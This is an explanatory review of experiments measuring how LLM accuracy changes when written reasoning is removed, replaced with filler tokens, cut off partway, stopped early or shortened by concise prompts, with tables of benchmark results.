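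Facts that a model can look up in parallel are easier. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still be unable, by 2026, to add uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. On similar sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 reached 85.7% accuracy when the prompt repeated the question five times. When the question also asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%, and the best result for Gemini 3 Pro was 36.0%.

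The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users cannot turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. This could make the scores too low. There is also a small chance that some reasoning went unreported, which would make them too high.

For mathematics, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) measures the same ability as the time a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half of the time without writing out its reasoning. This time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and has doubled roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

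So how much accuracy a model loses without written steps depends on its release date as well as the task. A problem that needed two or three written steps in 2023 may need none now.

### Filler tokens

Even with no written reasoning, the amount of text before the answer can affect accuracy. Filler tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, that an experimenter places between the question and the answer. They are the same for every question, so they can't record partial results as written reasoning does, but they give the network more positions at which to process the question in parallel.

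Tests on older commercial models found no benefit from filler text. In Greenblatt's multi-hop experiments, however, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

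*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found similar effects in open models. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The gain was only 3 points when the model had to recall two facts and add them. Dots and ordered numbers or letters all worked as filler, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

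Because these models are open, Brauer and colleagues could translate the network's internal state at each filler position into the tokens it most resembled. On sums of two facts, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing. They also copied the stored state of the filler positions from one question into another. With 100 dots, this made the model give the first question's answer about 13% of the time and made that answer much more likely overall, so the model was using what it had stored there.

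On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread the work of a single pass over more positions without adding sequential steps, as theory suggests.

The benefit is far from universal. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. They showed each model ten solved examples and compared direct answers with and without about 100 tokens of counting as filler. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the models.

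| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
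| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Models differ more in their accuracy without filler than in how much filler changes it. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the same arithmetic problems that GPT-5.2 mostly got wrong, so a test like this can go from showing a large need for written reasoning to showing none within one generation of models. The results for Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models are less reliable than the rest because their interfaces don't let an experimenter write the start of the model's reply.

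Extra computation on the question may also not fully explain why filler helps. In one test with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading the question, and some of the benefit remained. They also note that filler helps much less than ordinary written reasoning on the same problems.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Many experiments compare the same model with its built-in thinking mode on and off. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on two sets of questions, and ran the models that have both modes once in each. The table below covers four of these models. The simple set contains 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimeters are in a meter-long rod, and 133 easy mathematics problems. The hard set contains 550 puzzles on subjects such as graphs, games and logic, and 60 competition problems.

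| Model | Simple, off (%) | Simple, on (%) | Hard, off (%) | Hard, on (%) | Tokens on hard set, off | Tokens on hard set, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 | 2,229 | 14,035 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 | 1,501 | 12,057 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 | 2,223 | 13,858 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 | 1,943 | 13,072 |

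Thinking added 1.4 to 4.8 points on the simple questions, where the models used roughly 700 to 1,600 thinking tokens per question, and 22 to 37 points on the hard ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking on did better than a 235-billion-parameter one with thinking off.

The gap comes partly from how Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a general question in the simple set only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They kept a type of task in the hard set only if the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking beat the 235-billion-parameter model without thinking by more than 10 points. The sets therefore show that both kinds of question exist, but not how common each kind is or how much accuracy models would lose without thinking on an ordinary mix of questions.

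The last two columns show that with thinking off, the models still wrote around 2,000 tokens on a hard question, which leaves plenty of room to work through a problem in the answer. The experiment therefore compares a long trace with a shorter one, and forcing the models to answer immediately would probably have lowered their scores further.

Ariel and colleagues ran all of these conditions on the same eight models, seven of them from the Qwen family. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 43.1% for forced answers, 56.6% for requested answers, 95.5% for ordinary chain-of-thought and 84.6% in the built-in thinking mode. On MATH-500, the averages were 39.6%, 53.3%, 90.2% and 85.5%, in the same order. The thinking mode scored lower than chain-of-thought mainly because some models ran past a limit of 30,720 tokens, and the researchers counted these unfinished answers as wrong. On tests of this difficulty,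 most of the gain in accuracy came from writing out a solution. The thinking mode's much longer traces added little for the models that finished, though they may matter more on problems as hard as those in OptimalThinkingBench.

### Tasks where written reasoning hurts

Removing reasoning sometimes raises accuracy. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained two versions of existing language models to decide whether statements in formal logic were true. One version learned to write a proof before its verdict, and the other to give the verdict directly. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

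The result depended on the task's breadth and depth. Tong and colleagues call a task broad if there are many different statements of a given size, and deep if each one takes many steps. The versions that wrote proofs usually did better on the two broad sets, especially in larger models, while the direct versions did better on two narrow sets. The largest difference was about 50 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. Statements of this kind can need extremely long proofs.

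The errors suggest why this result may not contradict the theory that problems with many steps should benefit most from writing the steps down. The versions that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgments, but on deep problems they often failed to finish, so they gave no verdict. The models also learned to write longer traces than necessary, because their training proofs came from a fixed search procedure and included its dead ends. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, suggests that long traces "dilute the information needed to reach the right answer". This resembles the attention account of Guo and colleagues, but the supporting theory comes from a much simpler task, and Tong and colleagues caution against using it to explain how the language models failed.

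The experiment also compares two ways of training a model, so it doesn't show what happens when someone turns off reasoning in a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Such a model has more freedom to find a shorter way to reach an answer.

Reasoning can also make a model worse at a job even as its accuracy goes up. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) studied models that flag unsafe text and models that detect claims unsupported by a source document. A company that screens millions of harmless messages can tolerate only a few false alarms, so it raises the confidence required to flag a message. The important measure is then recall, the share of unsafe messages that the model still catches.

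Chegini and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained to reason before judging whether a message was unsafe. At its ordinary setting, it classified 80.6% of messages correctly, catching 76.9% of the unsafe ones but also flagging 15.3% of the safe ones. When they allowed it to flag at most 1% of safe messages, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones. Under the same limit, the version that did not reason caught 40.0%.

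This happens because the model becomes more confident as it reasons. Chegini and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the next word would be "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% at the start of the trace to 99% by the end. Once a trace has argued for a verdict, that verdict is almost certain to come next, even when it is wrong. Wrong answers then have probabilities as extreme as correct ones, so no threshold can separate them. Without reasoning, wrong answers tended to have more moderate probabilities.

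This finding applies to confidence taken from token probabilities. When the models stated their confidence in words instead, reasoning improved recall slightly, but the stated confidence was much less useful overall and caught nothing at the 1% limit on several test sets. Combining the probability scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each but required running the model twice. A filter that can use only one mode and must rarely raise a false alarm may work better without reasoning, despite the lower overall accuracy.

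## Experiments that stop reasoning partway

To measure how accuracy changes as a model reasons, experimenters let it write a full reasoning trace, cut the trace at several points, and make the model answer from each partial trace. The results show how much accuracy a user would lose by stopping the model at a given point, whereas comparing the model with and without reasoning measures only the two extremes.

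### Cutting a trace and forcing an answer

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2023 to test whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences of its chain of thought as after ten, the last eight probably had little influence on the answer. Researchers now use the same method to study how much reasoning a question needs.

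The experimenter runs the model normally and saves its trace. They keep only the beginning, for example the first 512 tokens, and add the marker that ends the thinking section. They then write the start of an answer and let the model complete it. They score this answer, repeat the process for other cuts and questions, and plot accuracy against the position of the cut. In the apples problem, a cut after "23 − 20 = 3" would test whether the model can do the remaining addition without writing it down. A cut at zero tokens gives the forced baseline from the previous section.

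*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning and starts its answer with "The final answer is" and an open box, which the model has at most 64 tokens to fill. Traces with more than 30 steps are cut at about 30 evenly spaced points.

The cap on the answer's length matters because a model may keep reasoning after the thinking section closes. If a model stops at 500 tokens and then reasons for another 1,000 in its answer, its score overstates how accurate it is after 500 tokens of reasoning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 2,048 tokens for each final answer and searched the answers for words such as "wait" and "hmm" and for thinking markers that reappeared. They found these signs in nearly half of the early stops for Qwen3.5-4B but in almost none for gpt-oss-20b, though a word search is a crude test.

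Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, avoided this by allowing only one token for the answer. They tested three Qwen3 models and the two gpt-oss models on two multiple-choice sets. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions on many subjects with ten options. They cut every reasoning trace into tenths. At each cut, they measured the probability of each answer letter as the next token and took the most probable letter as the answer.

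Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 30.8–42.3% with no reasoning to 49.0–73.1% with the full trace, depending on the model. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 40.4–50.4% to 61.1–79.4%. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace, so cutting off the end would have lowered accuracy considerably. The result can be very different when the cuts depend on the reasoning itself rather than on its length. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) made cuts at points where the model was unsure of its next token, and removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by only 8.6%.

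Full traces also turned right answers into wrong ones on 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Not all of these are cases of overthinking, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and reasoning can then lead it from a lucky guess to a wrong answer.

The measurement method caused a large drop in Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy between the 90% cut and the full trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had written its answer in box notation, which pushed it towards the letter A when it had to reply with a single token.

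### Length, form and content

Filler tokens can raise accuracy in some models, so a longer partial trace might help only because it is longer or looks like reasoning. Ballon and colleagues tested this by replacing the traces with other text of the same length. The table gives the range across models and both question sets.

| Text in the thinking section | Change in accuracy from no reasoning (points) |
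|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Length alone had almost no effect on accuracy, and well-formed reasoning about the wrong question often led to lower accuracy than no reasoning. Most of the gain therefore came from what the model had worked out about the particular question. The shuffled traces may have kept some of their benefit because they still contained the right numbers and terms.

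### Runs that have already finished

Cutting a trace into tenths requires knowing how long it will be, and half of one trace might be 200 tokens while half of another is 5,000. Users and developers normally set a token limit instead. Some runs finish within the limit and others don't, which makes the results easy to misread.

Carlon and colleagues set fixed limits on reasoning. If a run finished before the limit, they kept the model's answer. Otherwise, they forced the model to answer when it reached the limit. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. With no limit, the model got 76.8% right.

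| Limit (tokens) | Runs still going (%) | Accuracy of runs still going (%) | Accuracy of all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| 512 | 80.6 | 52.4 | 60.0 |
| 2,048 | 31.0 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
| 8,192 | 5.8 | 51.7 | 76.6 |

Scoring only the runs still going would make 8,000 tokens of reasoning look useless, because each row of that column covers a different set of questions. Easy questions tend to finish first, and judging by the table, about 92% of the 97 runs that finished within 512 tokens were right. The remaining questions are harder, so their average accuracy can stay flat even while the answers to individual questions improve.

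For gpt-oss-20b on the same questions, the average accuracy of unfinished runs even fell, from 43.4% with no reasoning to 35.5% at 512 tokens and 24.0% at 2,048, while the accuracy of all runs rose from 43.4% to 64.1% and then 71.1%. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives the same explanation for some reports that accuracy drops at long budgets. Ballon and colleagues also found that shorter traces were more often right, but they could not control for question difficulty, so this is weak evidence that brevity helps.

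The accuracy lost to a given token limit depends on how much a model normally writes. On MMLU-Pro, stopping at 2,048 tokens lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 6.0 points compared with its full traces. The same limit lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because that model had finished about 96% of its runs within the limit.

### Finishing sooner or reasoning better

Suppose a new prompt makes a model more accurate when its reasoning is stopped at 512 tokens. The model may have reasoned more efficiently, so that its unfinished runs were further along, or it may have finished more runs by then. Final accuracy and average length can't separate these explanations. Carlon and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens (a "matched horizon") and recorded which of the two had finished.

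They used several outcome measures, which they call readouts. They measured both the share of runs that had finished with the right answer by the limit and accuracy across all runs, with forced answers for the unfinished ones. To isolate the quality of the reasoning, they looked only at pairs in which neither run had finished and placed both partial traces under the same ordinary prompt, so that the new instruction could not affect the answer directly. They also recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option. As a check, they let the model write an answer of up to 16 tokens instead of taking its most probable letter, and the main results held.

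The first prompt told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it could use and asked it to choose a suitable strategy. This shortened the traces by 12–17%, but the stated limit hardly mattered. When it rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond only went from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens, and only 1.9% of runs stayed within the smallest limit. When reasoning was stopped after the same number of tokens with and without the prompt, accuracy differed by between −0.5 and +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and between −0.9 and +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Only the 2.0-point gain, at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero. Judged only by its shorter traces and similar final accuracy, the prompt might have seemed to make reasoning more efficient.

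A plainer instruction, which asked for very concise reasoning and a usable answer quickly without specifying a number, worked better. On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. The share of runs that had finished correctly by 512 tokens rose more, from 18.2% to 31.9%, because most of these additional runs would have given the right answer anyway if the researchers had forced one at that point.

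Some of the gain came from better unfinished reasoning. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the concise runs were 2.7 points more accurate, even after the instruction was no longer visible to the model. At the looser limit of 2,048 tokens, the overall gain fell to 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

Carlon and colleagues also tested the effort settings of the gpt-oss models. They compared each completed run at low or medium effort with a high-effort run on the same question, cut off at the same number of tokens. The completed runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate in all eight combinations of model, question set and effort level. The gap was larger on competition mathematics problems without answer options. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b got 61.2% of these problems right, compared with 19.2% for high effort cut off at the same length, although this test used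 only one run per setting.

The comparison behind these large gaps favors low effort because it stops each pair when the low-effort run has just reached its conclusion, while the high-effort run may still be setting up the problem. When Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens, lower effort led by 2.8–19.0 points. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4–15.8 points to this lead. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the difference within those pairs was never clearly above zero.

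Lower effort gives better early answers mainly because it finishes sooner. Its reasoning also differs from the start, with more digits and operators and fewer mentions of other approaches, and a simple classifier could tell the three effort levels apart from the first 64 tokens with about 70% accuracy. But these differences did not make the unfinished reasoning reliably better. Low effort is the better choice under a hard limit of 512 tokens, though high effort can be more accurate when it has time to finish.

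### Limits without a forced answer

A model that is forced to answer early can still use whatever it has worked out so far. Many real limits are harsher because they end the output without prompting for an answer.

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) studied which reasoning formats still work when tokens are tightly limited. They told GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to reason only in program code, only in natural-language comments, in both, in any way they liked, or not at all. For each model and format, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then reran it with limits of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that number. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

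Code held up best for Gemini, which solved 43% of problems with 30% of its usual tokens and 47% with half of them. With comments alone, it solved none at either limit. Mixing code and comments was not the best option for any model. In free reasoning, Grok still solved 83% of the problems with a tenth of its usual tokens, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek solved none. DeepSeek solved 17% with half of its usual free-reasoning tokens and 53% when told not to reason at all.

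Su and colleagues suggest that an incomplete chain of natural language misleads a model, whereas half a program still conveys the method. A simpler explanation is that many of the shortened runs never reached an answer. Su and colleagues do not describe ending the reasoning and asking the model for an answer, so a trace cut off one line before the end would score the same as one that was nowhere near a solution. Ballon and colleagues and Carlon and colleagues did force answers, and found that partial reasoning gave higher average accuracy than no reasoning.

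Blank answers are common enough to produce a result like this. In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no answer to 51.2% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, before the researchers added a method for recovering cut-off runs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) treats a comparison between thinking and non-thinking runs as meaningful only if both kinds of run produce answers at similar rates.

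There are two more reasons for caution about *Broken Chains*. DeepSeek's 53% may include some written reasoning, since models often reason despite instructions not to. The scores are also all consistent with a test of only 30 problems, in which case each problem would be worth more than 3 points. The results still suggest that a model that normally writes a lot can do worse than one that answers immediately if a cap ends the output without asking for an answer.

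### Taking steps out of the middle

Cutting off the end of a reasoning trace removes its last steps, which may not be the least useful. Some experimenters instead choose which steps to remove.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem from GSM8K. In one condition, they deleted some intermediate steps and ended the text with "Therefore, the answer is:". In one problem, a weight bench can hold 1,000 pounds and its owner wants to stay 20% under that. The partial solution showed that 20% is 200 pounds, then left out two subtractions and ended with the request for an answer.

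Across 100 problems per model, average accuracy fell by 2.2 points, from 95.2% to 93.0%. Nearly all of the drop came from small models. Ministral 3B lost 15 points and Ministral 8B lost 10, while nine of the 13 models lost no accuracy.

The large models were free to write the missing steps again, so this doesn't show that they can do without them. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the steps, while Ministral 3B guessed. The test therefore measures whether a model notices and repairs a gap, on problems that are easy for most current models. A wrong step lowered accuracy more than a missing one. When Aravindan and Kejriwal put an arithmetic error into the partial solution, average accuracy fell by 18 points, and Ministral 3B's fell by 58.

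Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, prevented models from repairing gaps in their reasoning. They used harder mathematics problems that five open models could usually solve only with reasoning. First they cut off everything after the point where the model had enough to answer. Then they removed sentences one at a time, forcing an answer after each removal, and put a sentence back if the model got fewer than four of five attempts right without it. They had already removed any sentence that gave away the answer.

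On average, 18–31% of the steps in the shortened trace were enough, depending on the model and problem set. But the search needs the correct answer and a finished trace, so it can't save any tokens on a new question. It is also hard to tell from the text which steps matter. When the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the steps by importance, it ended with more steps left than when it tried removals in random order. The models' internal states were more informative, and a small classifier could use them to separate necessary from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy, even before the model had written the later steps.

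### Stopping when the answer seems settled

Early-exit methods have to decide when to stop a model's reasoning while it is still in progress. Some force the model to give trial answers at certain points in the trace and stop when several in a row agree. Others measure the model's confidence or train a small classifier on its internal states.

*Think Faster Than Words* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes shortcut decoding, which combines such a classifier with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. Depending on these signals, the method either stops at once or first checks that the reasoning is stable. On several mathematics benchmarks, it used about 35% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with comparable accuracy.

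Early exit can also help a model reach the right answer. In one example from *LYNX* (2025), a run answered correctly after 2,543 tokens on a problem where the model would otherwise have repeated itself until it hit a limit of 16,000. In another, the run skipped repeated checks and used 258 tokens instead of 1,105.

Results for a wider range of methods are less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues replayed the same stored traces through ten methods, not including shortcut decoding, on five models and eight benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, in percent, with five of the methods.

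| Method | What it checks | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4 | 51.0 | 61.1 |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty in the trace | 82.4 | 51.4 | 60.9 |
| PUMA | Trial answers and new content | 79.9 | not tested | 60.5 |
| DEER | Confidence in a short trial answer | 77.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 60.1 | 42.4 | 59.3 |
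| TERMINATOR | A trained predictor | 45.0 | 41.0 | 54.9 |
| No thinking | – | 38.1 | 38.5 | 53.6 |

Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy largely by stopping late, so it saved few tokens. Methods that saved more tokens usually lost more accuracy, and the trial answers also used tokens. TERMINATOR's poor result may be partly due to the audit, since Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain it and used only mathematics problems. On factual questions, some methods did worse than no reasoning. For example, Qwen3.5-4B got 52.4% right with thinking off and 46.5% with DEER.

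Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy a perfect stopping rule could reach. For each question, they tried 12 token budgets and picked the smallest one that gave a correct answer. This raised gpt-oss-20b to 89.4% on mathematics and science, above its score with full reasoning. The figure is probably too high, because 12 attempts at a multiple-choice question give a model many chances to guess right, and a real stopping rule can't use the correct answer to decide when to stop.

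A good early exit could gain more from preventing overthinking in some subjects than in others. Once gpt-oss-20b had given a correct forced answer, later attempts on the same trace were wrong less than 4% of the time on three mathematics benchmarks, but 13.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Most methods failed much more often by stopping too early than by missing a correct answer that the model later abandoned.

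### Confident and wrong

An early exit based on confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose along the trace for both right and wrong answers, and on MMLU-Pro the gap between the two shrank. Carlon and colleagues found the same problem in completed runs of the gpt-oss models. The model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21–36% of the lower-effort runs, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort runs cut at the same length. A rule that stops at 95% confidence would accept all of those wrong answers.

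Waiting for several trial answers to agree can also fail. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that a model can repeat the same wrong trial answer for several steps while it is still working on the problem. PUMA, the method introduced in that paper, therefore also checks whether the reasoning has stopped adding anything new. CoDE-Stop uses changes in the model's confidence over time. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), correct runs tended to become confident early, while the confidence of wrong runs kept fluctuating. The audit suggests that this pattern doesn't carry over reliably to other models and tasks.

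Stopping a model at a wrong answer lowers accuracy only if the model would have corrected that answer by continuing. Otherwise, stopping early saves tokens without affecting accuracy. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* frames this as a comparison between the probability that the answer is right if the model stops now and the probability that it will be right if the model continues. A confidence score estimates only the first, at best. *TERMINATOR* (2026) notes that on harder problems, the model may need the reasoning after an answer first appears to correct itself, so a stopping rule that removes repetition on easy questions can also remove necessary checks on hard ones.

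Letting a model continue from a flawed partial trace often doesn't correct the error. Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them partway, and either forced an immediate answer or let the model reason further. The forced answers were right 20–30% of the time, and answers after a long continuation were right 27–38% of the time. In 36–56% of the continuations, the model returned to its original wrong answer. Ballon and colleagues had stronger models continue the wrong partial traces of weaker ones on GPQA Diamond. The stronger models recovered in 43–68% of cases when given the first fifth of the trace, and in 26–50% when given the first four fifths.

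## Experiments that ask for brevity or lower effort

Most people who want shorter reasoning add a phrase like "be concise" to the prompt or turn down the effort setting, rather than cutting a trace at a chosen token. Developers sometimes write a limit into a product's instructions, such as the word limit Anthropic put in those for its programming tool Claude Code.

### Concise prompts

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. The other added "Be concise" and used a shorter example. Replies to the concise prompt were 48.7% shorter on average. Overall accuracy fell by 2.95% for GPT-3.5 and rose by 0.25% for GPT-4, and both changes were small enough to be chance. On the two mathematics exams,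 though, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69%, a loss mostly hidden in the average across all ten exams. GPT-4 had no significant loss in mathematics.

A year later, Xu, Xie and colleagues at Zoom (2025) tried a stricter version in *Chain of Draft*. They told models to use at most five words per reasoning step and showed them handwritten examples. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some away and has 12 left. The draft reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". The table shows results on GSM8K with and without the examples.

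| Model | Examples shown | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Draft (%) | Tokens, chain of thought | Tokens, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 53.3 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 205 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 64.6 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 190 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | no | 56.9 | 94.8 | 84.4 | 278 | 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 61.9 | 90.4 | 65.5 | 249 | 74 |

Xu and colleagues describe the accuracy with examples as comparable, but the drop from about 95% to 91% means that both models made about twice as many mistakes while using 80% fewer tokens. On easier tasks, the drafts did not reduce accuracy. Both models tracked a series of coin flips perfectly either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on questions about sports with 14 tokens than with 189.

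Without examples, Claude wrote longer drafts, and its accuracy was barely higher than with no reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data contains little text in this style, so models abbreviate poorly without examples. Small models also lost more accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, fell from 59.1% to 43.1%.

These scores are out of date because the models are from before built-in reasoning became standard. But asking for brevity still shortens reasoning in newer models, as it did for Qwen3-14B in the matched-horizon tests.

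### The fewest tokens a question needs

In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng looked for the point at which shortening a model's reasoning starts to reduce accuracy. They tried 31 prompts on three sets of mathematics problems. Some prompts limited the number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others changed the form of the reasoning, such as by allowing only equations, forbidding spaces, or asking for Chinese.

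Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against average length for each prompt and found that most prompts fell close to a single curve. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o got 81% right with 586 tokens when told to think step by step, 80% with 415 tokens when told to be concise, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. When it gave only a final answer, it got 42%. They conclude that the length of the reasoning matters far more than its form.

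That holds less well for weaker models. GPT-4o mini got 68.8% right with 189 tokens of numbers and equations, but only 56.6% with 259 tokens of abbreviated words. The Chain of Draft results don't fit a single curve of accuracy against length either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with 40 tokens when it had example drafts to follow than with 74 tokens when it didn't.

Lee and colleagues then propose that each question has a "token complexity" for a given model, a minimum length of reasoning above which the model answers correctly and below which it fails. To estimate this minimum, they record the length and correctness of the model's 31 replies to the question, then choose the length that separates right replies from wrong ones with the fewest mistakes.

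Suppose a model gives six replies of 8, 20, 35, 60, 90 and 200 tokens, and only those with 35, 60 and 200 tokens are right. A threshold of 35 tokens, which predicts that shorter replies are wrong and all others are right, fails only on the 90-token reply, and no other threshold does better. For a real competition problem, the estimated threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and its predictions were wrong for only two of the 31 prompts.

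Across models and problem sets, these thresholds sorted 90–97% of replies correctly and predicted each prompt's overall accuracy with an average error of about 6% or less. Both figures make the idea look stronger than it is, because Lee and colleagues estimated the thresholds from the same replies they used to check them. Easy questions inflate the first figure further. If a model answers a question correctly under 29 of 31 prompts, a threshold of zero sorts 94% of those replies correctly. A harder test would be to estimate the thresholds from some prompts and predict the results of the others.

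The thresholds also give an estimate of how short reasoning could get if a model used only the minimum number of tokens on every question it can solve. For GPT-4o on the competition problems in MATH-500, this would average 172 tokens, compared with 635 for the step-by-step prompt and 505 for "be concise". No real prompt will reach 172, since the model would have to predict each question's threshold and use exactly that many tokens.

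Models adapted somewhat without being told to, writing more on harder questions even when the prompt set a fixed word limit. Asking GPT-4o to estimate how many tokens it needed and then keep to that number worked slightly worse than telling it to ignore grammar. The only method that got close to the ideal had the model answer first without reasoning, then reason at length if that answer was wrong. This saves a lot of tokens but requires a way to tell that the first answer was wrong.

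### A large gain on selected problems

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) argues that brevity can make large models much more accurate, because writing at length leads them to make mistakes. The experiments described above all treat brevity as reducing accuracy or, at best, leaving it unchanged.

Hakim ran 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave only those 115 problems to three small and four large models under three prompts: the original, one that asked for a brief reply (such as a mathematical solution in under 50 words), and one that asked for the answer alone.

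| Models | Original prompt (%) | Brief (%) | Answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40.2 | 66.5 | 61.7 |
| Small | 84.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 |

Asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points on problems that Hakim had picked because large models did badly on them. If brevity changed nothing on the other 1,370 problems, accuracy over the whole set would rise by only about 2 points.

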